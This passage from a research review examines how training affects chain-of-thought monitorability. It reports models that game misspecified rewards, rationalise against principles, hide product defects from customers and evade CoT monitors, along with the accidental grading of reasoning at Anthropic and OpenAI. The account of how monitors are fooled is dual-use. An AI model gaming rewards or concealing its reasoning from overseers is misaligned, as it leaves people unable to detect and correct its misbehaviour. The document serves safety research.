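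Outcome reward could also encourage models to guess an answer, check that it fits and then present it as a solution. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) studies such shortcuts on science benchmarks. When the reward depends on the final answer, guessing and checking is always better than giving up, and a correct guess gets the same reward as a full derivation. The paper presents this explanation as a conjecture and proposes a controlled training experiment to test it.

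*The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (Howe and Carroll, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that training can make traces more like justifications. Howe and Carroll used reinforcement learning to train Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to favor behaviors such as recommending a larger reward later over a smaller one now. They did not penalize any kind of reasoning, though they did penalize leaving out the markers around the trace and the answer. They then tested the model with a "constitution", a list of principles in its instructions that called for the opposite behavior.

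As training went on, the model followed the constitution less often, and the reasoning in its traces increasingly distorted the principles to fit what it did anyway. Howe and Carroll call this motivated reasoning. In one run, a model trained to comply with harmful requests justified writing a racist essay by saying it would "get people angry, thus raising awareness and thus leading to social change". The effect appeared in all five of their settings, including harmless ones. Models trained to prefer safe choices and models trained to prefer risky ones both justified those choices when the constitution required the opposite.

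The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite score how motivated each trace was on a scale from 1 to 5. One researcher independently scored 50 traces and came within one point of Gemini on 46. But the main tests may have encouraged justification, because in four of the five settings the instructions asked the model to state the response it thought was right before it considered the principles. When the researchers simply told the model to follow the constitution, motivated reasoning usually still increased, but less steadily. Each test set also had only about 60 examples.

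A motivated trace may be an accurate record of how the model reached its answer and still mislead a monitor. Howe and Carroll had an untrained copy of Llama 3 8B judge whether each answer followed the constitution, once from the answer alone and once with the trace as well. As training progressed, the judge approved a growing number of answers with the trace that it correctly flagged without it. These traces argued that the answer was acceptable. In OpenAI's frontier training run, by contrast, seeing the trace helped the monitor because the agent often stated its intent to cheat.

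As a monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was misled in this way much less often, in at most 2 of 60 cases regardless of how long the monitored model had trained. Howe and Carroll point out that developers often use small models as monitors to save time and money. A developer who has to use a small monitor could run it both with and without the trace, and send a stronger model any case that the monitor flags without the trace but approves with it.

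## Pressure on the answer that changes the reasoning

Developers can keep the chain of thought out of the reward, but they still have to grade the answer, which they reward for being correct, safe and pleasant to read. Drori, Marks and colleagues argue in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2025) that grading the answer can also obscure the chain of thought, because the same model writes both.

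*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) describes two ways feedback on the answer can affect the trace, using terms from Marks and colleagues. Parametric spillover occurs because the same weights produce the trace and the answer, and conditional spillover occurs because the answer depends on the trace before it. If a developer penalizes a model for mentioning cheating in its answers, either process can make the model stop mentioning it in its traces while it continues to cheat.

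### How a penalty on the answer reaches the trace

In parametric spillover, a penalty that makes the sentence "I skipped the tests" less probable in answers also makes it less probable in traces, unless the weight change depends on something that distinguishes answers from traces, such as the marker that ends the trace.

Conditional spillover can occur without any habit spreading. In an example with invented numbers, an agent always uses a forbidden shortcut, and the tests always pass. The agent earns a reward of 1 for passing, but 0 if its final message mentions the shortcut. Half of its traces discuss the shortcut openly and half don't. The grader never sees the traces.

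| Trace | Share of attempts | Final message mentions the shortcut | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 50% | 60% | 0.40 |
| Silent | 50% | 10% | 0.90 |

The average over all attempts is 0.65. By the policy-gradient rule, every token of an attempt that earns 1 gets the multiplier +0.35, and every token of an attempt that earns 0 gets −0.65. These multipliers apply to the trace as well as the message. For open traces, they average

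$$0.4 \times 0.35 + 0.6 \times (-0.65) = -0.25$$

and for silent traces +0.25. Training therefore makes open traces rarer, although the agent cheats just as often after a silent one.

The pressure on the trace arises because the agent's message mentions the shortcut 60% of the time after an open trace and 10% of the time after the other kind. If the agent learned to leave the shortcut out of its message even after an open trace, so that both figures were 10%, the two kinds of trace would earn the same reward and the pressure would disappear. If the agent could adjust each habit separately, the penalty would at first push about equally hard toward fewer open traces and toward leaving the shortcut out of the messages that follow them. A developer who wanted only the change in messages would probably also get fewer open traces.

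A penalty for actual misbehavior works the same way, but the result may be better. If traces that openly plan to cheat lead to cheating that is penalized, and traces that don't mention cheating lead to honest work, then the developer wants training to remove the open plans. The penalty causes problems when the grader misses cheating more often after a trace that doesn't mention it, or when the grader penalizes admitting to cheating rather than the cheating itself.

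*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Mitrani and colleagues in which supervising only the output also produced obfuscation, which carried over to new tasks. Schulz considers it unclear whether this kind of pressure could also lead to encoded reasoning. In the invented example it wouldn't, because the agent can use the shortcut just as well without writing about it.

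### Separating the reasoning from the answer

One remedy is to have one model write the trace and another read it and write the answer. An update to the answering model then can't change how the reasoning model writes, which prevents parametric spillover. Schulz, who credits the idea to Daniel Kokotajlo, adds that two models can use a private code only if both understand it. Freezing the answering model, so that training no longer changes it, therefore pushes the reasoning model toward ordinary language.

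Separate models don't prevent conditional spillover if the reasoning model still learns from the reward for the answer. In the example above, open traces would still earn 0.40 and silent ones 0.90, whichever model wrote the final message. The developer would have to reward the reasoning model only for passing the tests, so that both kinds of trace earn 1, and apply the penalty for mentioning the shortcut only to the answering model.

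A developer can make the same division within a single model by limiting which tokens each part of the reward can affect. Anwar and colleagues do something similar for another purpose, using one part of the training signal to update only the trace tokens and another to update only the output tokens. In the example, this division would stop the penalty from acting on the trace through the policy-gradient rule. But the same weights would still produce both texts, so a habit could spread between them. Preventing both kinds of spillover requires separate models as well as separate rewards.

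Training several models takes more computing, and a frozen model doesn't improve, which limits the whole system. Restricting the penalty to the answer can work for wording, which the answering step can learn without changes to the reasoning. But if the penalty is for a harmful act that the model plans in its trace, the plan stays as likely as before, and the model has to learn to abandon it when it answers. A monitor could still see the plan, but the model might also follow it more often than if training had discouraged the planning.

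Schulz also describes a three-part version, in which a "mind" writes the trace, a frozen paraphraser rewrites it, and a "mask" reads the rewritten version and answers. Marks and colleagues have partly demonstrated this arrangement. The paraphraser is meant to destroy codes, though Schulz cites an experiment in which two models, after enough training, learned to pass hidden messages through a paraphraser. Paraphrasing doesn't protect against omission, because if the trace leaves out the shortcut, the paraphrase will too.

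Another proposal, called incremental steering, switches from the model in training to a frozen one at a random point in the trace. Training updates only the last step before the switch, so the reward can't reinforce earlier steps that only the trained model could use. The method could make learning less effective, and nobody had implemented it when Schulz wrote in October 2025.

### Rewarding something other than the stated task

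The penalty in the invented example targets an admission. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, from October 2026, examines a more ordinary mistake, a reward that favors the wrong behavior regardless of what the model writes about it. The researchers trained gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b and a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model from NVIDIA on three tasks in which the prompt stated one goal and the reward favored another.

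| Task | Goal in the prompt | What earned the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | Stay within a word limit | Exceeding the limit |
| Judging two responses | Judge them fairly | Strongly preferring the response labeled as Gemini's to the one labeled as Claude's |
| Coding | Pass all the tests | Passing at least one test and failing at least one |

For the judging task, the researchers chose pairs that human raters had liked equally, so a fair judge would score them the same. They also trained a control version of each model with a reward that matched the prompt. The control models produced hacked answers 5% of the time on average. Models trained with the flawed rewards did so at least 93% of the time in writing and judging, and about 60% in coding.

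The monitor, GPT-5.6 Luna, read the prompt, the goal and the trace, but not the answer. It flagged only 18% of the attempts that ended in a hack. In the writing task, the traces mostly discussed how to stay within the length limit, but the answers that followed could be three times that long. In the judging task, the traces rarely mentioned which company's model had written a response. In some coding runs, the traces shrank to phrases such as "Output code", which gave the monitor almost nothing to read.

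The researchers used two versions of g-mean². The first measures whether the monitor can tell which answers will be hacks, adjusting for hacks that would have occurred anyway. If a model hacks 60% of the time and its control 15%, only three quarters of the model's hacks are due to the flawed reward, so a monitor that catches three quarters of them gets the full score. The second measures whether the monitor can tell which reward shaped the model. Scores averaged 0.13 on the first version and 0.17 on the second, where a coin toss would score 0.25.

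The study's monitorability scores were low throughout training, so they don't show a fall from a high level, despite the title's claim that misspecified rewards degrade monitorability. Hacks were rare at the start, so the monitor had little to find, and once they became common they still didn't appear in the traces. The measurements support the narrower claim that a model can learn to exploit its reward almost every time without this ever showing in its traces.

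Baker and colleagues' baseline agent, by contrast, wrote openly about its cheating, perhaps because tampering with tests takes some planning. Writing too much or preferring Gemini is the same habit in every answer, and a model can acquire it without ever planning it. The prompt also told the models to do the opposite, so they could write about that instruction instead. But traces can stay uninformative even without this contradiction. With the word limit removed from the prompt, the monitor's scores fell for two of the three models. They rose for gpt-oss-120b because it listed many topics to cover, and the monitor treated a long list as a sign of a long answer.

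In another test, the researchers gave traces from the hacking models to the original, untrained models, which then wrote the answers. With traces from the writing task, the untrained models exceeded the word limit 85% to 93% of the time. The monitor judged most of these traces compliant, yet they still led the untrained models to exceed the limit, probably because the traces contained long lists of topics. Conditional spillover would produce this pattern, since the reward reinforces any trace that tends to lead to a long answer, even if the model writes in the trace that the answer will be short.

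In coding, the untrained models produced hacked answers only 26% to 36% of the time, about half as often as the hacking models did, so more of the coding hack may come from how the trained model writes code after its reasoning. The untrained models also sometimes ignored the supplied reasoning and did their own, which would also lower the rate.

A stronger monitor helped only where the trace contained a clue. Compared with the older GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-5.6 Luna raised the two scores by 0.09 and 0.12 on average, but it caught no more hacks in the judging task. In that task, a single score of 0.9 for Gemini's response could be an honest opinion, so someone would have to compare many judgments to see the bias, and they could do that from the answers alone.

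### Telling the model what the reward favors

The researchers base their remedy on the observation that models mainly discuss what is in the prompt. They finish the flawed training run, then show another language model some of the answers with their rewards and ask it to describe what the reward favors. It writes eight descriptions, and the researchers keep the one that most improves the original model's reward when added to the prompt. They then train the original model again, with the description in the prompt for half of its attempts, but they update the model as if the description had been absent from every prompt. This teaches the model to bring up the description even when it isn't in the prompt.

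| Task | Predicting which answers are hacks | Predicting which reward shaped the model |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 0.21 → 0.47 | 0.32 → 0.68 |
| Judging | 0.02 → 0.38 | 0.02 → 0.27 |
| Coding | 0.16 → 0.25 | 0.17 → 0.82 |

The figures are average scores over the three models, before and after the remedy. The monitor flagged 85% of hacked attempts, up from 18%. Traces in the coding task included statements such as "We need to produce buggy solution". The two scores differ so much in coding partly because code that failed every test didn't count as a hack, even when the model wrote in its trace that it intended to fail.

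The remedy requires a second reinforcement learning run, and it led to more false alarms. These were worst for control models in the judging task. Their reward was described as favoring an exact tie regardless of quality, and the monitor flagged traces that reasoned this way, although the models were doing what the researchers wanted. The results also varied between models. On the writing task, gpt-oss-120b hacked 45% of the time after the remedy, down from 100%, and the score for predicting its hacks fell from 0.23 to 0.17.

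The remedy doesn't stop the hacking, though, which fell only from 87% to 79% on average. A developer who reads that the reward "favors the response authored by Gemini" would do better to fix the reward than to train a model to report that it follows it. The descriptions may therefore be the most useful part of the method, because they don't require the second run. Training the model to state the reward makes more sense when the developer has a description but can't find or fix the flaw behind it.

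### What a model learns about being watched

Training can also change a trace without any reward. In 2026, Haskins, Chughtai and Engels fine-tuned models to predict the text of synthetic documents, as in pretraining. The first documents taught the models to hide known product defects from customers. The researchers then trained two versions of each model, one on more documents about this behavior and the other on documents about a monitor that looks for signs of it in the chain of thought and whose alarms lead to the model's shutdown. Both versions were trained on the same total number of documents, none of which included an example of a trace.

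All eight models that learned about the monitor deceived customers without detection more often than their controls. For gpt-oss-120b, undetected deception rose from 1.7% of all responses in the control to 25.7% in the model that knew about the monitor. Among responses where there was a defect to hide, it rose from 3.1% to 50.9%. The model that knew about the monitor didn't deceive more often overall (38% of responses, compared with 46% for the control), but the monitor caught only about 32% of its deception, compared with about 96% of the control's.

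The traces no longer focused on the defect. Another language model judged whether each trace would have been plausible if the product had no defect. It rated 93.8% of the control's traces as implausible in that case, but only 38.4% of the traces from the model that had information about the monitor. That model often wrote in general terms about what information to share with the customer.

The model seems to have learned in training that someone reads its traces and looks for deception, and then applied that fact to a later task. Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning, because the fact isn't in the prompt. Spillover can't explain the behavior, because no grader rewarded a discreet answer and the documents contained no discreet traces to imitate. Korbak and colleagues had suggested that future models might hide their reasoning because they know they are monitored.

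Haskins and colleagues are unsure how much of the effect comes from such reasoning. The model may simply have learned to avoid the concepts that the documents associated with alarms. A reader of their post suggests that the model, which had also learned to keep internal information from outsiders, may have applied the same rule to its traces once it learned that outsiders read them. Either explanation would account for traces that omit the defect without assuming a wish to deceive the monitor. The documents described both a monitor and a threat of shutdown, so comparing the two versions can't show which of these mattered.

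The model apparently still used its chain of thought. With reasoning on, it deceived customers undetected in 25.7% of responses. With reasoning off, it deceived them in 16.6%. The researchers argue that if the model had stopped using its chain of thought, the first figure should have been no higher than the second. Turning off reasoning can change a model's behavior in other ways, but the gap suggests that vague deliberation, without the incriminating detail, was enough to help the model deceive.

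The effect was smaller where the misbehavior required more written-out reasoning. In a harder task, an agent had to steal credentials, which meant composing a complete command. When gpt-oss-120b learned about the monitor, detection fell by 7.4% on the turns where it carried out the theft and by 22.5% on other turns, where it could stop mentioning its secret task.

Detection fell most for the models that were best at changing their chain of thought when instructed to, with a correlation of 0.80 across only eight models. The researchers also applied direct pressure by training gpt-oss-120b on coding problems with a loophole and penalizing traces that revealed its use. Models that had learned about the monitor began to hack undetected about 40% faster than the controls.

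Anwar and colleagues reproduced the main effect, in a somewhat weaker form, with gpt-oss-120b before testing a way to reverse it with later training. When there was a defect to hide, their version of the model denied it in 55.6% of responses, and the monitor caught 39.5% of these denials. About a third of all responses in these cases were therefore deceptive and undetected, compared with half in the original study.

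The documents gave the models far more concentrated exposure to the subject than ordinary pretraining would. Haskins and colleagues therefore say the result shows that this can happen, not that it is likely in today's models. They suggest keeping documents about monitoring out of pretraining data, or making models less able to control their traces. Filtering can't remove the knowledge completely, because a model can also encounter it in use. Schulz expects widely deployed models to come across detailed text about hiding their reasoning, including research papers.

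### How large the effects are

Direct pressure left the monitor with the least to catch, though the available figures allow only a rough comparison.

| Training | Model | Share of misbehavior the monitor caught |
|---|---|---|
| Documents about the behavior only | gpt-oss-120b | about 96% |
| Documents about a monitor | gpt-oss-120b | about 32% |
| Documents about a monitor, repeated by another group | gpt-oss-120b | 39.5% |
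| Misspecified reward on the answer | Average of three models | 18% |
| Reward for passing tests and evading a monitor of the trace | Qwen2.5-7B | 1.4% |

The last figure comes from Anwar and colleagues, who trained three such models and picked the one that hacked most. It agrees with the near-zero recall that Baker and colleagues found after their direct penalty, but the two studies used different tasks and monitors. The study of misspecified rewards included control models, but these rarely hacked, and the monitor's scores were low throughout training. We therefore can't tell from the 18% how much the misspecified rewards reduced the monitor's ability to detect hacking.

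Pressure on the answer could matter more in practice even if its effect is smaller, because a developer can choose not to grade traces but can't train a useful model without rewarding its answers, and some of the rewards for complicated tasks will be wrong. OpenAI put no direct pressure on the traces of the gpt-oss models, so earlier grading of their reasoning is unlikely to explain the results. Keeping the trace out of the reward did not protect these models from the effects of later training.

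These experiments used open models and short training runs, much smaller than the reinforcement learning behind a leading commercial model. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, an assessment of a training error at OpenAI, Redwood Research says it is very plausible that spillover from rewards on outputs affects the company's models more than that error did. It thinks that training new models on the outputs of older ones, which could pass on traces that are hard to monitor, may also have a larger effect than the error. It warns company staff and outside activists not to focus too much on keeping graders away from the chain of thought, since that may not be enough.

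This is an informed opinion about frontier models, not a measurement. A laboratory could measure conditional spillover by training two copies of a model with the same rewards, but letting penalties on the answer update the trace in only one. It would then compare how much misbehavior a monitor catches in each.

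## Graders that saw the reasoning by accident at Anthropic and OpenAI

OpenAI and Anthropic both had rules against grading the chain of thought, and both broke them by mistake. In 2025, OpenAI advised other developers to avoid "strong" direct pressure on the chains of thought of frontier models (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Most Forbidden Technique*). By 2026, OpenAI's own rule no longer had that qualifier. In a post on how well models can control their reasoning, Korbak, Carroll and Baker mention OpenAI's "ongoing commitment" to put no direct optimization pressure on its frontier models' chains of thought. Anthropic said that it does not train against monitors that read the chain of thought, apart from two exceptions, one of which was an error.

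### Anthropic's leaks

Reinforcement learning takes place in environments, each of which supplies tasks and the code that computes the reward. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) reports that a technical error let this code see the chain of thought in some of the environments used to train Claude Mythos Preview, a model that only a small set of customers could use. The error affected about 8% of the model's episodes (complete attempts at a task), which came from three areas: operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

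A grader that receives a trace puts pressure on it only if the trace's contents can affect the reward. A program that checks the totals in a finished spreadsheet gives the same reward whatever the trace contains. But a carelessly written program that searches everything it receives for the right answer would reward a trace that listed several candidate answers, as long as one was right. Some of the reward code included preference models, which are trained to score responses as people would and might give higher scores to reasoning that sounds careful or friendly. Anthropic said in April that it did not know whether the error had significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning.

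The other exception was that Anthropic had trained the model on some transcripts from earlier models after running them through filters with access to the chain of thought. Training on transcripts filtered this way also puts pressure on the chain of thought.

Anthropic's tests gave mixed evidence about the leak's effects. In SHADE-Arena, a model tries to complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. Earlier models almost never succeeded when they wrote long chains of thought, but Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time. Mythos Preview was also much more capable than its predecessors, which could explain this result without the leak. On a similar test that Anthropic considers closer to its internal use, Mythos Preview did slightly better or slightly worse than Claude Opus, depending on the setting. It was worse than Opus 4.6 at keeping a password secret through a long conversation.

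In another test, Anthropic replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, and the model's accuracy did not fall. This is good evidence against encoded reasoning in mathematics, but not against the model leaving things out of its written reasoning.

By August, Anthropic had found more leaks. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) quotes its new estimates of the share of episodes that exposed the chain of thought and that Anthropic trained on:

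| Model | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | 2.7% |

In April, Anthropic estimated 8% for Mythos Preview. The August estimate is lower, perhaps because the new estimates count only episodes that Anthropic trained on. Redwood Research later applied the 8% figure to Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 as well, but the August estimate for Opus 4.6 suggests that 8% was far too high for that model.

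Mowshowitz treats the August estimates as lower bounds. Anthropic admits it had believed almost all the leaks were fixed until it found more on further analysis.

According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic now believes that the leak substantially damaged Mythos Preview's monitorability, as reflected in its SHADE-Arena results, though it sees no evidence that the model's traces are less faithful. This is a stronger conclusion than Anthropic drew in April, and the model's greater capability could still explain the results instead. Training a second copy without the leak would distinguish the two explanations, but it would be very expensive.

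A commenter on a Redwood post suggested checking whether the model's control over its chain of thought differs between software engineering and the three exposed areas, which would take far fewer resources. A difference would be some evidence that the exposure had an effect, although the areas also differ in other ways. Finding no difference wouldn't rule out an effect, because Mitrani and colleagues found that a learned habit of omission can spread to tasks outside training.

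### Whether Anthropic could have caught the error

Redwood responded to the April disclosure with a post titled *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. The post lists two earlier exposures. Claude Opus 4's chains of thought had been exposed to the training signal, apparently because Anthropic had not been clear about whether it wanted to avoid this. Later, a separate technical error exposed the chains of thought in fewer than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. Redwood argues that Anthropic should have reworked its process after noticing that error.

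In what it calls wild speculation, Redwood guesses that many groups were building environments in parallel and that nobody was responsible for checking all of them for leaks. It suggests that someone could have inspected 100 random samples of exactly what the reward code received. If a share p of episodes is exposed, the chance of finding at least one exposed episode is

$$1-(1-p)^{100}$$

An audit of 100 samples would almost certainly have caught the error in Mythos Preview, where the grader saw the reasoning in 8% of episodes. The chance of including at least one such episode would have been more than 99.9%. Redwood also thinks that a few hours' work should have been enough to catch the error earlier, in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. That now looks optimistic for Opus 4.6, because Anthropic estimated in August that only 0.2% of episodes were exposed. At that rate, 100 samples would have had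 only an 18% chance of including an exposed episode, and an auditor would have needed about 1,500 for a 95% chance. If the fault lies in the environment's code, it would be more efficient to inspect a few samples from every environment.

Redwood also proposes an automatic test that changes only the chain of thought in a finished episode and recomputes the reward. If the reward changes by more than its usual random variation, the chain of thought is influencing it. The developer has to choose the changes carefully, because a grader that reacts only when a model admits to cheating would pass a test that only shuffled sentences in honest traces. Redwood estimates that a process to catch faulty environments somewhat reliably before training would have taken one person a couple of weeks to build.

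Redwood cares less about the harm from this error than about what it suggests for later models. If a developer can't be sure that it trained a model as planned, its safety tests may give it false confidence. Such mistakes will also become more likely as AI systems take over more of the development work. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood thinks Anthropic's models write down less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do, and that training is largely responsible, but he doesn't think the accidents are the main cause. He suspects Anthropic's models don't distinguish strongly between the chain of thought and the answer, and sometimes think in the answer, which would make spillover more likely.

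Redwood does not consider the incidents typical of Anthropic's safety work, and concedes that the company's risk assessment relied little on the chain of thought, so protecting it had not been a top priority. Anthropic's April account supports this. In it, Anthropic calls reading a model's reasoning an unreliable way to detect attempts at harm in general. It claims only that if some information is missing from a trace, the model probably isn't using the trace to reason about that information step by step, which limits how sophisticated its hidden reasoning can be.

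Even so, the assessment relied on the chain of thought indirectly. Part of Anthropic's confidence that it would detect misbehavior came from tests in which models failed to keep secrets while reasoning, and grading the chain of thought can train a model to keep them. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic says in its August report that many of its other claims would fail if its models had strong covert capabilities. The leaks of reasoning to graders therefore matter more to Anthropic's argument than Redwood's concession suggests.

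### What OpenAI found in its past training runs

In the same post, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' chains of thought free of such pressure, citing how openly o3 wrote about misbehaving. OpenAI later reported that it had made the same kind of mistake. It had built a system that automatically detects training on the chain of thought, scanned past training runs with it, and found several cases. OpenAI published the findings in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* (2026) after sharing an early draft with Redwood.

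The graders were language models that read transcripts of attempts and gave scores used to calculate the reward. During parts of some recent models' training, the transcripts included the chain of thought. According to Redwood's review of OpenAI's post, an affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. If that percentage refers only to the part of training where the problem occurred, the share of all attempts was smaller. GPT-5.4 Instant was also affected. Korbak, Carroll and Baker had named GPT-5.4 Thinking as the first model for which OpenAI would report controllability, in the same sentence that mentioned OpenAI's commitment not to put such pressure on the chain of thought.

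OpenAI concluded that the error was unlikely to have had substantial effects on monitorability. It compared the scores of a grader that saw the chain of thought with those of a grader that didn't. The scores differed no more than they did between graders that saw no chain of thought but had slightly different prompts.

This comparison would have revealed a grader that relied heavily on the chain of thought, but it could miss a weaker influence because graders ordinarily disagree to some extent. Redwood thinks graders with different prompts might disagree 3% of the time, in which case the comparison couldn't rule out a further 1% of disagreement caused by the chain of thought. Redwood would like OpenAI to publish the average difference in reward between the two kinds of grader, relative to how much rewards vary during training.

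Even that average could miss a rare but consistent penalty. If 1 trace in 1,000 contains an admission of misbehavior, a grader could mark down every such trace and hardly change the average. A more sensitive test would give the grader pairs of transcripts that differ only in whether the trace contains an admission.

OpenAI also tested the models themselves, using the monitorability score that Guan and colleagues had developed. The score stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training, which makes a large, general loss of monitorability unlikely. This doesn't rule out an effect from the grading, since something else in the same stages might have improved monitorability and offset a loss. An average over many tasks can also hide a decline in a few of them. In an earlier OpenAI study of two frontier training runs, monitorability fell on some tasks where the models could manage with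 less reasoning, although the average changed little during training.

For GPT-5.4 Instant, OpenAI repeated the training and found that the score was unaffected. This is the most convincing of its comparisons because it controls for other changes during training. OpenAI did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking, which produces more reasoning for a monitor to read.

In April, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) had released most of the test data and the code for the score with *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, so other developers can run much of the same check if their own graders see the reasoning by accident. They also added a filtering method that makes the intervention tests less sensitive to noise. The score covers only behavior that the tests elicit, so it might not change if a model had occasionally mentioned an unwanted goal during training and then stopped.

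OpenAI also ran experiments that deliberately applied pressure to the chain of thought. Various amounts of reinforcement learning did not change the properties it examined, such as how confident the reasoning sounded. All but one of these experiments applied the pressure to more samples than the error had affected in any released model. Redwood finds this evidence compelling for the properties OpenAI tested. But reinforcement learning may change some properties faster than others, and Redwood would like to see similar experiments on whether a model stops mentioning misaligned tendencies.

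### Redwood's assessment of the evidence

Redwood mostly agrees with OpenAI. It says the investigation removed about 80% of the additional concern that learning of the error would have raised about deploying the affected models. It estimates perhaps a 3% chance that the grading led these models to suppress mentions of power-seeking goals or other worrying things.

Such a change could go unnoticed. Redwood imagines that a model mentions power-seeking goals in 0.1% of the traces the affected grader sees, and that the grader lowers the reward only for those traces. The model could learn to stop mentioning the goals while the rest of its chain of thought stayed the same. OpenAI staff told Redwood they considered this unlikely but could not share their reasons.

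In this scenario, a monitor would probably still catch the model trying to do something damaging, since the model's traces would still show what it was doing. But researchers would lose evidence earlier, when they were looking for signs that the model had bad goals. They might then deploy the model without a warning they would otherwise have had, or use its outputs to train its successors.

Whether the evidence is convincing depends on how much the reader trusts OpenAI. Redwood finds the post very reasonable if the gaps in it have innocent explanations, but "absolutely not convincing" to someone who assumes that OpenAI reported its results selectively. Before publishing, OpenAI added answers to Redwood's most important questions. It did not disclose the total amount of reinforcement learning, which Redwood considers the most important missing fact but which is commercially sensitive.

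### Why the laboratory results can still be right

OpenAI's finding does not conflict with Baker and colleagues' experiment. The monitor in that experiment checked every trace for cheating, but the grader in OpenAI's accident was shown only a small share of the traces and, as far as is known, was not checking for admissions.

A rough calculation shows how large the difference can be. Let f be the share of attempts in which the grader sees the chain of thought, and d the average reward that an open trace loses in those attempts compared with a silent one. The average disadvantage of an open trace is then f × d. In the earlier invented example of a monitor like Baker and colleagues', candid cheating earned 0.05 and silent cheating 0.95, so

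$$f \times d = 1 \times 0.90 = 0.90$$

Now suppose that a grader sees 1.5% of the traces, and that seeing an open one lowers its score by one point out of ten in 1% of cases. That is an average loss of 0.001 in the attempts it sees:

$$f \times d = 0.015 \times 0.001 = 0.000015$$

The disadvantage in the first case is 60,000 times as large. If the change in a model is proportional to both the difference in reward and the number of attempts, the weaker pressure would need 60,000 times as many attempts to have the same effect. Redwood reasons similarly and knows of no strong evidence against this scaling, but suggests that frontier model teams probably know much more. Some training algorithms, such as DeepSeek's, enlarge small differences in reward when all the answers are equally good.

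The effect of the error also depends on how seeing the chain of thought changes the grader's scores. If it changes some scores at random, the changes will roughly cancel out over a long run. If the grader gives higher scores to traces that explain a plan clearly, training may make traces more open. A model learns to hide misbehavior only if some traces reveal it and those traces tend to score lower. The figures of 5.1% for Mythos Preview and 1.5% for GPT-5.4 Thinking therefore aren't enough to determine which error was worse without knowing how seeing the reasoning changed each company's scores.

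Long training could make up for very weak pressure. Redwood suggests that GPT-5.4 Thinking's training might have involved ten trillion tokens. If a grader saw the chain of thought in 1.5% of that training and reacted to it 1% of the time, it would have affected 1.5 billion tokens. For a scenario where the grader reacts to only 0.1% of the traces it sees, Redwood calculates that 1.5 in 10,000 attempts would be affected, but the correct figure is 1.5 in 100,000, or about 150 million tokens. Redwood argues that even 1.5 in 10,000 might amount to more reinforcement learning than almost any published experiment on the subject has used. The correction weakens this argument for the 0.1% scenario but does not refute it, because the ten-trillion-token total is only a guess.

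### What the companies changed

OpenAI's detection system could now catch a leak before it affects a released model. OpenAI has also begun to report controllability in the system cards for new models. Korbak, Carroll and Baker call this measure a "canary" for early signs that models are getting better at shaping or hiding their reasoning. They warn that low controllability doesn't guarantee high monitorability, and that direct pressure on the chain of thought could still reduce monitorability.

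Anthropic's new controls aim to keep leaks below 0.1% of episodes, according to a news item on the investment platform Webull. The rate for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was 2.7%. But even a low percentage may matter if the exposed episodes come at an influential point in training. Redwood thinks this could have been true of the earlier Opus 4.6 error, which affected fewer than 0.01% of samples but came near the end of training.

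The two companies also differed in how they used outside reviewers. OpenAI revised its analysis before publication in response to Redwood's criticism. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand an outside audit of the company's risk reports but had not done so, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic says it discloses its failures partly to encourage other developers to look for similar ones.

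Correcting the graders doesn't undo what earlier models learned. Anthropic trains each new model early on with transcripts from previous ones, going back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Mowshowitz concludes that the graders' access to the reasoning has permanently made the chain of thought less reliable in all of Anthropic's future models. "Permanently" is too strong, because a developer could change the transcripts it starts from or train away the habit of leaving such content out.

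## GPT-6 Astra: more control over its reasoning and less need of it

In early 2026, OpenAI's research on its models' chains of thought was mostly reassuring. Monitors that read the chains of thought usually worked, and the models could rarely change how they wrote them when asked. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release on September 3, 2026, could often make such changes, and it needed a chain of thought less often. Its chain of thought also gave monitors less information.

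### Monitorability before Astra

In December 2025, Guan and colleagues tested OpenAI's reasoning models and three from other developers on 13 evaluations with 24 environments. OpenAI's post on the study describes most frontier models as fairly, though not perfectly, monitorable. In almost every setting, a monitor did substantially better with the chain of thought than with only the actions and the answer. Scores were very low on Scruples, a test of whether a monitor can detect reasoning aimed at pleasing the user.

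Longer traces generally went with higher scores, so the researchers tried to get more text from models that had written little. After a model answered, they asked it a follow-up question, such as whether it had used a hint in a meaningful way, and gave the monitor the model's chain of thought for that question. This raised scores, especially for models that had reasoned briefly the first time. Giving the monitor only the answer to the follow-up helped less, so the models seem to have disclosed more in their reasoning than in their answers.

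In the two frontier training runs mentioned earlier, average monitorability rose in the first steps and then changed little. OpenAI concluded that reinforcement learning at the scale used then did not materially reduce monitorability, but said that much larger runs might.

A larger underlying model could also have made the chain of thought harder to monitor, because it does more computation for each token and can work out more in its activations before it writes anything. OpenAI trained a series of models whose pretraining compute spanned a hundredfold range and gave them all the same reinforcement learning tasks. The monitorability tax described earlier, which a developer incurs by choosing a smaller model that reasons for longer, comes from this comparison. The size of the tax is uncertain because OpenAI trained each model only once, and one in the middle of the range did not fit the trend.

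### Asking models to control their reasoning

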